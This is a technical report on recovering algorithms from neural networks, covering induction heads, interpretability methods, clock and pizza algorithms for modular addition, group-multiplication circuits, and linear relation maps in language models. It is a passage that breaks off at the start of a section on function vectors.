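# Recovering algorithms and inferential structure from neural networks

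## What it means to recover an algorithm from a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the internal computations of neural networks. A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers that govern this arithmetic, called weights, come from training on examples. Engineers choose the training method, but they do not write the procedure that the trained network carries out. Researchers have to work it out from the weights and the activations, which are the numbers the network computes between input and output.

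Much of what researchers have found this way consists of features, which are directions or units in a network's activity that each stand for one recognisable concept. Researchers often look for directions because single units, or neurons, can respond to several unrelated things. For example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

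Even a very long list of features can leave out how the network gets from one concept to another. OpenAI, for instance, published visualisations of every significant layer and neuron in eight vision networks. They show that InceptionV1 has a unit for wheels, one for windows and one for cars. To check whether the network builds the car unit from the other two, one has to look at the connections between them.

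A circuit is a set of features or components together with the connections through which they produce a behaviour. Olah and colleagues argued that circuits could be studied in as much detail as features, and their best-worked example is a circuit that detects curves. A 5-by-5 grid of weights links an early, crude curve detector to a later, better one, and the strong positive weights in the grid form the shape of the curve. The later unit therefore responds when the earlier one has detected pieces of curve at each point along that shape. The researchers used this understanding to set all the weights by hand, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals. They admitted that the trained network also contained many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

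A recovered algorithm is a procedure, stated outside the network, that describes how the network computes its answers across many inputs. Scientific knowledge lies mostly in relations, mechanisms and procedures, so even a complete catalogue of a network's concepts would give only part of what it has learned. This report examines how far researchers have got in recovering those relations, mechanisms and procedures.

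### The parts of a transformer

Many of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does the following to the stream h:

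h′ = h + Attention(h)
h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After any number of layers, the residual stream equals the original token vectors plus everything the components have added to it. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can ask what each component contributed.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key computed at every position up to that point. Where the query and key match well, the head "attends" strongly, copying a large share of a third vector, the value, from the matching position. Where the head copies from is thus computed separately from what it copies. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately, expanding it into more dimensions, applying a nonlinear function and compressing it again. Each layer has a set of heads followed by an MLP, and GPT-3 has 96 layers. The model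 uses the final vector at a position to compute a score for every token that might come next.

### The induction head

Language models predict later parts of a text better than earlier parts because they have more preceding text to draw on. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it involves no change to the weights. Some measure it by giving a model a few worked examples of a task (the "few-shot" setting). *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measures it more broadly, as the drop in prediction error between the 50th token of a text and the 500th.

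In the simplest case, a text contains A B and later A again, and the model predicts B. For example, after "Mrs Dursley", a second "Mrs" makes "Dursley" likely.

A researcher who had only the features might find one at the last position that represents the token A and another that raises the score of B. Both labels would be right, but the researcher still could not tell how the network arrived at B. It might have memorised that B tends to follow A, it might be raising the score of any token already in the text, or it might have located the earlier A and copied the token after it. All three methods give B here, but they give different outputs on other texts.

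Elhage and colleagues answered this question for transformers with two layers and no MLPs by finding a circuit of two heads. A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of B now contains information about the A before it. At the second A, a head in the second layer, the induction head, computes a query that matches keys containing that information. It therefore attends to B and raises B's score. A single ordinary head cannot do this, because an attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions compared, and the original vector for B contains no information about the token before it.

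In one-layer models the same researchers found something closer to a learned look-up table of which tokens tend to follow which others. The two-layer circuit follows a rule that holds whatever A and B are. To check this, they gave the model a string of random tokens repeated three times, where memorised statistics could not help, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions.

The rule also predicts mistakes. Olsson and colleagues compared one model before and after its induction heads formed, on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The later version was better at predicting the repeated name "The Dursleys" and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", which comes after two instances of "Mrs Dursley". In a stronger test, they altered the architecture so that each key could blend the current token with the previous one, which otherwise requires a previous-token head. One-layer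 models normally develop very little in-context learning, but with this change they developed it.

How much in-context learning the circuit explains depends on the model. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence. Induction heads appeared early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, in the same period that the in-context learning score jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a logarithmic unit of prediction error). In a 13-billion-parameter model, they also found heads that copied random sequences and, on other texts, matched words across English, French and German. From this they proposed, with explicit caution, that a looser kind of induction head might account for most in-context learning in models of any size.

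The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning now looks too broad, at least for few-shot tasks. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) removed heads from 12 language models and found that few-shot performance depends mainly on function-vector heads, whose activity encodes the task as a whole. This was clearest in the larger models. Many of these heads began as induction heads earlier in training, so the older account may describe a stage in their development.

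### Probes, patching, ablation and steering

Most of the evidence for any recovered algorithm comes from a few methods, which support claims of different strength. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods in detail.

A probe is a simple model trained to read some quantity from a network's activations, such as the part of speech of a word. If it succeeds, the information is present, but later layers may never use it. A probe can also succeed by picking up something merely correlated with the target, such as word frequency when the target is part of speech. A very flexible probe may even compute the quantity itself instead of reading it from the activations. One safeguard is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much better it does on the real ones. If a probe fails, that is little evidence that the information is absent,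 since it may be there in a form the probe cannot read.

Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from another input and measures the change in the output:

effect = score(normal run) − score(patched run)

The score might be the margin by which the model prefers the right answer. In the induction circuit, a researcher could replace the previous-token head's output at B with its output from a text where a different token came before B. If the two-head account is right, the model's preference for B should then fall. A large effect shows that the model's output depends on that activation for those inputs, but it does not show what the component computes. The result can also vary with the choice of replacement input.

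Ablation tests whether a component is necessary by removing it or replacing its output with a constant. The results can mislead in both directions. Other components may compensate for the loss, so that an important component appears unimportant. Ablation can also seem to improve an ability because of how that ability is measured. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most of the heads other than induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning. Their score is the difference between early and late predictions, and a model that has become worse at ordinary prediction has more room to improve as it reads more context.

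Researchers steer a network by adding a direction to its activations, or subtracting one, to change its behaviour. For example, adding a "refusal" direction to a chat model's residual stream makes it decline more requests, which shows that the direction can influence refusal. But the added vector may disturb several features at once, or work through a pathway the network does not normally use, so successful steering is weak evidence about how the network ordinarily produces its output.

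Researchers combine methods and assess how faithful a description is, meaning how closely it matches what the network does, including under interventions. If a circuit is faithful, the behaviour should fail without it (necessity), and the circuit should reproduce the behaviour when the rest of the network carries activations from a corrupted input (sufficiency). Few small circuits meet both conditions. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance.

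### One input or many

A circuit can describe a single input or a whole task. Attribution graphs diagram which features contributed to which others on one prompt. They can be detailed, but a trace of "Mrs Dursley … Mrs" would not reveal whether the same two heads behave the same way on random tokens. Other methods average the effects over a dataset and keep the components that matter throughout, so the resulting circuit covers only the parts of the task that the dataset represents.

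To recover an algorithm, researchers must explain what each part of the network computes and how the parts fit together, in enough detail that a reader could carry out the steps without the network. A list of important attention heads doesn't provide this. Researchers have given such an explanation for a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces.

### Microscope AI

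Being able to carry out the algorithm's steps without the network matters most to people who hope to learn about the world from the network. A model trained on data that nobody fully understands may have picked up regularities that nobody has noticed. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) describes a proposal called microscope AI, in which people train a predictive model, use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned, and act on that knowledge themselves instead of having the model act. He gives the example of Google Translate, which people ordinarily use for its translations, while a microscope version would give them access to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in it.

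The motive was safety, since a model that takes no actions in the world avoids many of the dangers of one that does. In 2020 Hubinger added the condition that the tools should also verify during training that the model performs no optimisation, meaning that it doesn't search for ways to achieve a goal. This may be hard to guarantee, because a predictor that can answer "what is the best action for this agent?" probably has to run such a search.

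Olah doubted that microscope AI could compete with systems that act, but he was more hopeful that people could read networks at all. By Hubinger's account, he pictured something like reverse compilation, which would turn a network into code that people can understand, though the code might be as long as the entire Linux kernel. He also expected models well beyond human level to use concepts increasingly alien to people.

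The microscope proposal requires recovering procedures because people would use what they learn from the model without running it. Suppose that studying a translation system this way produced only a list of features, such as plural nouns, past tense and formal address. A linguist could not use that list to translate a sentence, or to work out which feature takes priority when two of them affect word order in conflicting ways, because the list doesn't describe how the network combines them.

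Recovering only a network's concepts can still be useful. Olah and colleagues found units in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, apparently a cue for the edges of objects against a blurred background. They had not anticipated this feature and counted it as a small success. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes several similar examples of microscope AI, such as chess concepts drawn from AlphaZero and visible traits of cells that predict protein expression in the immune system. In these cases, people learn something new to look for but do most of the reasoning themselves.

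### How to judge a case

Each case of recovery raises the same questions. Did the researchers recover features, a circuit, or a procedure that they could write down? What range of inputs does the finding cover, and how much of the network's behaviour on those inputs does it explain? How did they test it, and did they intervene on the network or only observe it?

Recovered algorithms also differ in novelty, which has three grades. A *rediscovery* is an algorithm that people had already described. A *new procedure for a solved task* is an algorithm that nobody had written down, for something people could already compute by other means. A *new capability* lets people do something they could not do before, and microscope AI would ultimately have to reach this grade.

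The induction head does well by these standards, except on novelty. Researchers recovered a full procedure and tested it with random tokens, ablations and a change of architecture. The procedure accounts for nearly all in-context learning in small models without MLPs and an uncertain part of it in large ones. It is still a rediscovery, because the rule that what followed A last time will follow it again is ordinary inductive reasoning, which gives the heads their name. Elhage and colleagues learned something new about transformers, but the novelty grades measure only whether the procedure was new to people.

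## Modular addition in a one-layer transformer

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where three hours after 10 is 1. In general, a + b mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out how it computes its answers. Theirs is still the fullest account of an algorithm inside a trained transformer. Because mathematicians understand the task completely, later researchers could also use it to test how reliable such accounts are.

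The transformer has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Its input is a, b and an equals sign, and at the equals sign it computes a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

### Addition as rotation

The algorithm places the numbers from 0 to p − 1 around a circle, so adding a number corresponds to rotating by an angle. It has four steps.

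1. The embedding, a table that turns each token into a vector, represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/p, and the whole number k is the frequency, meaning how many times the numbers go round the circle.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values according to two standard identities:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

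3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For each possible answer c, the network computes cos(w(a + b − c)) as a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), with the fixed numbers cos(wc) and sin(wc) as weights. It then adds these cosines over several frequencies w. A cosine is largest when its angle is a multiple of 2π, so c = a + b mod p gets the highest score.

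Take 3 + 4 mod 5. At frequency 1 the numbers lie 72° apart, with 3 at 216° and 4 at 288°. Their cosines and sines are (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). The identities give (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81 for the cosine of the sum and 0.59 for the sine. That is the point at 144°, which is where 2 lies. The scores for the five possible answers are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
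| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to pick out 2, and the second increases its lead from 0.69 to 2.5. The extra frequencies matter more with 113 numbers. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so the two frequencies together rule it out. An answer that is off by 16 still scores high at both, but a third frequency, 52, lowers its total score.

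### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

A Fourier transform splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied one to the embedding table, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable size. The later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

They then looked for the products in step 2. How strongly each head attends to a rather than b varies as a wave of a single frequency. In two of the heads, the values the head copies are waves of the same frequency. Attention multiplies its weights by its values, so the output of these heads contains terms such as cos(wa)cos(wb). The other two heads mainly amplify the embedding. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP, products of this kind at a single frequency accounted for most of the neuron's activity. The weights from the MLP to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten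 directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

Ablation showed that the network depends on this structure. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the predictions much worse, while removing everything except the five cut the loss (a measure of prediction error) by 70%. The researchers also replaced the scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines from step 3. This formula explained 95% of the variance in the scores and had a lower loss than the network, so what it leaves out is mostly noise.

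The account is weakest for the MLP neurons, which apply a function called ReLU. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons' outputs contain the right products, but they did not explain how ReLU produces them. Four more training runs gave the same algorithm with different frequencies, three or four in each.

### How the algorithm forms during training

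The network learned its training pairs early, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to measure what was happening before the jump. They calculated a *restricted loss* by keeping only those frequencies in the scores, which shows how well the trigonometric algorithm would do alone. They also calculated an *excluded loss* on the training pairs by removing those frequencies, which shows how well the network could do by memorisation.

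For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training data. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, its training and test losses barely changed, but the excluded loss rose, which means the network was coming to rely on the five frequencies. The algorithm was therefore largely in place before the test loss dropped sharply between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) removed the memorised solution.

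Researchers need the finished network to know which frequencies these measures should track, and they could not use the measures to predict when the jump would come. The analysis also took a lot of manual work, which is one reason for the attempts at automatic program extraction covered in a later section. Still, the description was specific enough to use in designing a network. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) builds the circular structure into the architecture to try to skip the long memorisation phase.

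### Clock and pizza

Other networks solve the same problem differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the algorithm above the *clock* and found it in a transformer with ordinary attention and p = 59. They then held the attention weights constant, so that the heads could no longer multiply. The network still learned the task perfectly, using a procedure they called the *pizza*.

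The pizza algorithm also starts with numbers on a circle, but it averages the vectors for a and b, which gives a point inside the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. Modulo 5, for example, the pairs (1, 1), (0, 2) and (3, 4) all sum to 2, and their midpoints lie on the line that runs from 72° to 252°. The network has to identify this line to find the answer.

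Because both ends of a line stand for the same answer, the network needs a function that ignores the sign of its input. The absolute value does this, and two ReLU neurons can compute it, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). An approximation, |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, then converts the angle of the midpoint into the angle of the sum. The two algorithms give these scores:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

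The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. At frequency 1, it is 0.81 for 3 and 4 modulo 5, but only 0.31 for 0 and 2. When a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is so close to the centre that it is hard to identify which line it is on. Using several frequencies makes up for this. Zhong and colleagues' network got 32.8% of answers right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

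The factor also distinguishes the algorithms. In the constant-attention network, the score of the correct answer varied with a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. When the researchers isolated single circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. Since a wrong algorithm can explain three quarters of the variance, a figure in the range that Barez and colleagues give for a typical circuit does not rule out a mistaken account.

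Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these two extremes. The networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks switched at higher attention strengths. Some seemed to combine the two. Many used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones, met the researchers' threshold for circular embeddings. The researchers did not explain most of these other solutions.

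### Multiplying permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each one. Another example is S₅, the 120 rearrangements (permutations) of five objects, where combining two permutations means doing one after the other. The test pairs are new combinations of permutations seen in training, so a network can generalise only by learning the rule, as *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) points out.

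Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on S₅ and several other groups, and concluded that the networks all use representation theory. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each group element, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b) and multiplies them to get ρ(ab). For each candidate c, it then computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are 2-by-2 rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

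In their main S₅ network, the traces for two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched ρ(ab) for the more important representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and inferred a different algorithm from the networks. They noticed that a neuron's input took only a few values, and that the permutations sharing a value formed a coset. Cosets are the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. In S₅, a typical coset contains all the permutations that move one particular object to one particular place.

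Suppose a neuron helps check whether the combined permutation moves object 1 to place 5. The first permutation moves object 1 to an intermediate place, and the neuron receives a number that depends on that place. The second permutation moves the object in some place to place 5, and the neuron receives the negative of that place's number. The two numbers cancel exactly when the two places are the same, which means object 1 ends up in place 5. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of object and place, are enough to identify the permutation without matrix multiplication.

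Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that did not fit the coset pattern, and accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks. They also predicted that replacing ReLU with the absolute value would help, because ReLU discards negative totals and a single neuron therefore misses some of the cases where the numbers fail to cancel. The replacement did lower the loss. They argued that most of the earlier evidence also fits cosets. For example, the scores follow the traces because counting the cosets that ab and c share gives similar numbers.

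Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described the individual neurons correctly but had not explained how they work together. Both teams had missed a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. For S₅, these can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron built from such vectors is constant on cosets and belongs to a single representation, and any neuron with both properties has this form.

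This explained a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks learned one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another of the same dimension. According to Wu and colleagues, a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common representation and 100 for the rare one.

Wu and colleagues also proposed a stricter test, which is that a correct explanation should make it possible to guarantee a network's accuracy without trying every input. They wrote a program that builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates how far the real network can depart from it. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on S₅, in about a third of the time it took to check every pair. It could guarantee nothing for roughly half of the networks, many of which deviated from the explanation in identifiable ways. The coset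 account gave no useful guarantee for any network, although Wu and colleagues accept that their way of turning it into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

They then repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results again appeared to support it. Passing these tests is therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although failing them would have disproved it.

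### Several explanations for one network

Clock and pizza are different algorithms in different networks, and researchers can tell them apart. The dispute over S₅ raises a harder problem because the competing explanations described the same kind of network and much of the evidence fitted both. An explanation is *identifiable* if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria lead to a single explanation. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the tests of *causal abstraction*, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

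Causal abstraction formally defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Researchers match each intermediate quantity in the algorithm to activity in some part of the network, then swap that activity between inputs. In the clock algorithm, one such quantity is the angle of a + b. If a network is computing 3 + 4 mod 5 and a researcher inserts the angle from 1 + 3, the output should change from 2 to 4.

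Whether a network matches an algorithm depends on which matchings researchers allow. In 2025 Sutter and colleagues proved, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, that if the matching can be arbitrarily complex, then under mild assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. They also perfectly matched an algorithm for a language task to models with random weights, which could not do the task. The matching itself had performed the computation, as an overly flexible probe can. Allowing only simple matchings, such as linear ones, avoids this result but assumes that networks store information in a simple form.

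One response is to require more kinds of evidence. Méloux and colleagues refer to a framework in which an explanation must satisfy several complementary criteria. Wu and colleagues' guarantees would be a demanding criterion.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, instead propose a more abstract description that the competing accounts share, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, the set of numbers with that remainder, and the two cosets have only one number in common.

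A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to use this way. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks instead use *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. Each frequency narrows the answer to one such set, and the overlap of these sets gives the sum. They prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of p, and they found about the same rate of growth in trained networks. Clock networks, pizza networks and plain MLPs all fitted the description, as did networks with up to four layers.

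The abstract algorithm covers both clock and pizza because it leaves out the difference between them, which is whether the network multiplies or averages. It therefore gives no reason to expect that a pizza network will perform poorly when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will appear for all groups, but they did not test the many groups between modular addition and the full permutation groups.

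*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) looks instead for what separately trained networks have in common. Schiffman's method finds a small subspace of the activations, the *core*, that is necessary and sufficient for the task. It then fits a linear rule to how the core changes when the sum goes up by one. In three transformers trained on addition modulo 53, that rule became a set of rotations just as the networks began to generalise. The method recovered these rotations without first guessing the form of the algorithm, as Nanda and colleagues had to do.

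The three networks used different rotations, and the number of rotations could change during training. With continued weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50 and came close to using all 26 possible frequencies. When Schiffman switched weight decay off after the networks had generalised, the cores stayed compact. The five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network may therefore depend partly on when training stopped. The core method is more general but less detailed, since it shows that the network rotates but not which steps produce the rotation.

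Non-identifiability matters more for predicting where a network will fail, which requires knowing the algorithm it really uses, than for learning a method from it, which requires only a method that works. Stander and colleagues doubt that the networks use the representation-theory algorithm, but they agree that it would multiply permutations correctly.

### How new the methods were

The clock algorithm is a rediscovery of known mathematics. Its identities are school trigonometry, and summing cosines over frequencies to test whether two remainders are equal is standard Fourier analysis. Zhong and colleagues call the algorithm familiar. Few people would add whole numbers this way, but large language models use a related method, which a later section describes.

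The pizza algorithm has a better claim to be a new procedure for a solved task, since Zhong and colleagues describe it as previously unknown. Chughtai and colleagues also knew of no earlier account of their general algorithm, but it did not come purely from studying a network. They credit its core idea to Sam Marks, after a conversation about representation theory and S₅. None of these methods lets people do something new, because they could already add remainders by ordinary arithmetic and combine permutations by following each object in turn.

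## Relations, functions and bindings in language models

Researchers trained each network in the previous section on a single operation. A language model learns from general text, so it has to handle thousands of relations, such as *is the capital of* and *is the opposite of*. Researchers can find a feature for Paris and another for France without knowing how the model represents the relation between them.

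Interpretability researchers commonly assume that a network represents something complex as a sum of feature vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that such a sum leaves out how the features are related. If a network adds its vector for a duck to its vector for a capybara, the result is the same whether the duck is sitting on the capybara or the capybara is sitting on the duck.

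A network could get round this by multiplying each vector by a matrix before adding it:

r = Ax + By

Here x is the animal on top, y is the animal underneath, and A and B are fixed matrices. Swapping the animals now gives a different r. If A and B map the features to nearly perpendicular directions, later layers can read one animal from r with little interference from the other. Attention heads similarly multiply the vectors they copy by their own matrices before adding them to the residual stream.

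With this scheme, the network would have two directions for *duck*, one for each role. Wattenberg and Viégas call such copies *echo features*. A search for features might list them separately, with no sign they are related, and a probe might pick up one copy while the model's behaviour depends on the other. A network could also link two things through a pointer, which records where in the text one of them is, or through a shared identifier, like an ID number in a database. Identifiers need not correspond to any concept, so a search for recognisable concepts could miss them.

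Most of this was conjecture, but by 2024 there was already some evidence of linear relations, pointers and identifiers in real language models.

### Relations as maps between vectors

When a language model processes the name "Miles Davis", its early and middle layers add information about him to the residual stream, such as the instrument he played and the town where he was born. If the text continues "plays the", later layers have to extract the instrument from this information. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) investigated what computation performs this extraction.

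Let s be the subject's vector at a middle layer and o the final vector, from which the model predicts the next word. The computation from s to o runs through many attention heads and MLPs. For some relations, the researchers could replace all of it with one formula:

o ≈ βWs + b

The matrix W and the vector b depend on the relation, while β is a single number for the whole model. The researchers call this a *linear relational embedding*, a name taken from a scheme Paccanaro and Hinton proposed around 2000.

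They obtained W from the model itself, without training anything. It is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. For a curve, the equivalent is the slope, and following the slope from a known point s₀ gives an estimate for other points:

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀)

To get the map for capitals, the researchers gave GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the prompt "The capital of {} is" with eight different countries. They calculated the Jacobian for each country and averaged the eight to get W, then averaged the remainders, F(s₀) − Ws₀, to get b. Between one country and another, o changed about four times as much as W predicted, so the formula includes β, which they set to 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J.

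Hernandez and colleagues then applied the formula to other countries and decoded each result into a word. The word matched GPT-J's own answer 84% of the time, and between 84% and 87% of the time when they reworded the prompt. They call this percentage the formula's faithfulness. They measured it only on the first token of the answer, and only for facts that the model gets right.

A formula can match a model's answers without corresponding to anything the model uses. The researchers therefore ran it in reverse. Suppose that o = Ws + b for Miles Davis and o′ = Ws′ + b for the guitarist Cat Stevens. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

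s′ − s = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Adding the right-hand side to the vector for Miles Davis should make the model answer "guitar". When the researchers added it, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band". They inverted only the stronger directions in W, because the weak ones mostly contribute noise. For capitals, such edits produced the intended answer 94% of the time. For almost every relation, the edits succeeded more often than the formula matched the model, so even an imperfect map can show which part of the subject's vector matters.

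Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts. In 48% of the relations, the formula reproduced the model's answers for most subjects. It reproduced 93% of the answers for superlatives. For company chief executives, no linear method they tried got above 6%, although GPT-J named 69 of them correctly. The worst results were mostly for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. The researchers suggest that these relations have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly in one layer.

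Even where the formula works, it summarizes the combined effect of many layers. Unlike the account of modular addition, it does not identify which heads and MLPs produce this effect. A later section follows individual steps of recall in one model, from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

### What the maps extract

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tested whether each map was specific to its relation by applying it to the subjects of every other relation. They found that many maps were interchangeable. A map for the gender people associate with an occupation worked about equally well on university degrees and personal characteristics, with a faithfulness of around 0.65 in each direction. Maps that return a country also formed an interchangeable group, whether the subject was a landmark, a city or a dish.

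Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly extract broad properties, such as gender or country, from whatever subject they are given. This weakens the claim that researchers have found the model's representation of a relation. If the same map returns the country a city is in and the country a dish comes from, it does not distinguish *is located in* from *originates in*. Some overlaps are unrelated to meaning. The map for a word's first letter also worked on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the plain adjective.

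The overlap also helps explain why the maps compress so well. In GPT-J, 47 separate matrices contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues trained a shared structure with fewer than a million numbers that gave more accurate answers than the separate matrices. It was much less impressive on new subjects, where it averaged 42% correct across a larger set of 79 relations, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common answer.

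They also tested whether the structure could produce maps for relations it had not been trained on. For ordinary relations, it could do so only when the new relation was nearly identical to an old one. For arithmetic relations such as "plus 6" and "times 9", its maps for new relations were 96% accurate. Arithmetic relations vary regularly, so a map for one may reveal more about the others.

None of this explains why capitals fit a linear map and chief executives do not. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) argue that the reason lies mostly in the subject's vector. They found the same wide spread in the newer model Olmo-3-7B, from 87.5% for capitals to 7.5% for a person's father. They built a readout called the *entity lens* using Jacobians from the neutral prompt "{} is known for". The lens contains no information about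 any particular relation, but across 28 relations, how highly it ranked the model's answer had a correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the relation's own map.

On this view, a relation fits a linear map when its answer is already prominent in the subject's vector before the prompt asks for it. The map for the gender of a first name fits better than the lens predicts, because there are only two possible answers. The maps for a person's father and mother fit worse than it predicts, because there are hundreds of possible answers and almost no two people in the data share one. Rohweder and colleagues also found that scoring only the first token can make a map look better than it is. When they asked the model which university people had attended, its answer for 54 of 91 people began with the word "University".

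*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such vectors. In its theory of a one-layer transformer, the subject's vector contains the answer to each relation in a part that a linear map can read. Probes of larger language models partly supported this, scoring 0.69 on facts about people and 0.44 on facts about films, where 1 means the right answer always ranks first. The evidence that models use this information comes from edits like the one that changed Miles Davis's instrument to the guitar.

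Linear maps may also be less prone to the competing explanations that arose with S₅. Rohweder and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Marconato and colleagues, who showed that under suitable conditions, if several models make identical predictions, a relation is linear in all of them or in none. Linearity would then reflect what a model has learned, not just one of many possible arrangements of its weights.

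### Function vectors

A prompt can also specify a relation through examples. Given "hot: cold, big: small, early:", a language model usually continues with "late", although nothing in the prompt mentions opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for where the model represents the task it has inferred.

They gave GPT-J many prompts like this for each task and recorded the average output of every attention head at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average. Some heads raised the probability of the right answer much more than others. They took the ten of the 448 heads with the largest effect and added up their average outputs for a task. They call this sum the task's *function vector*.

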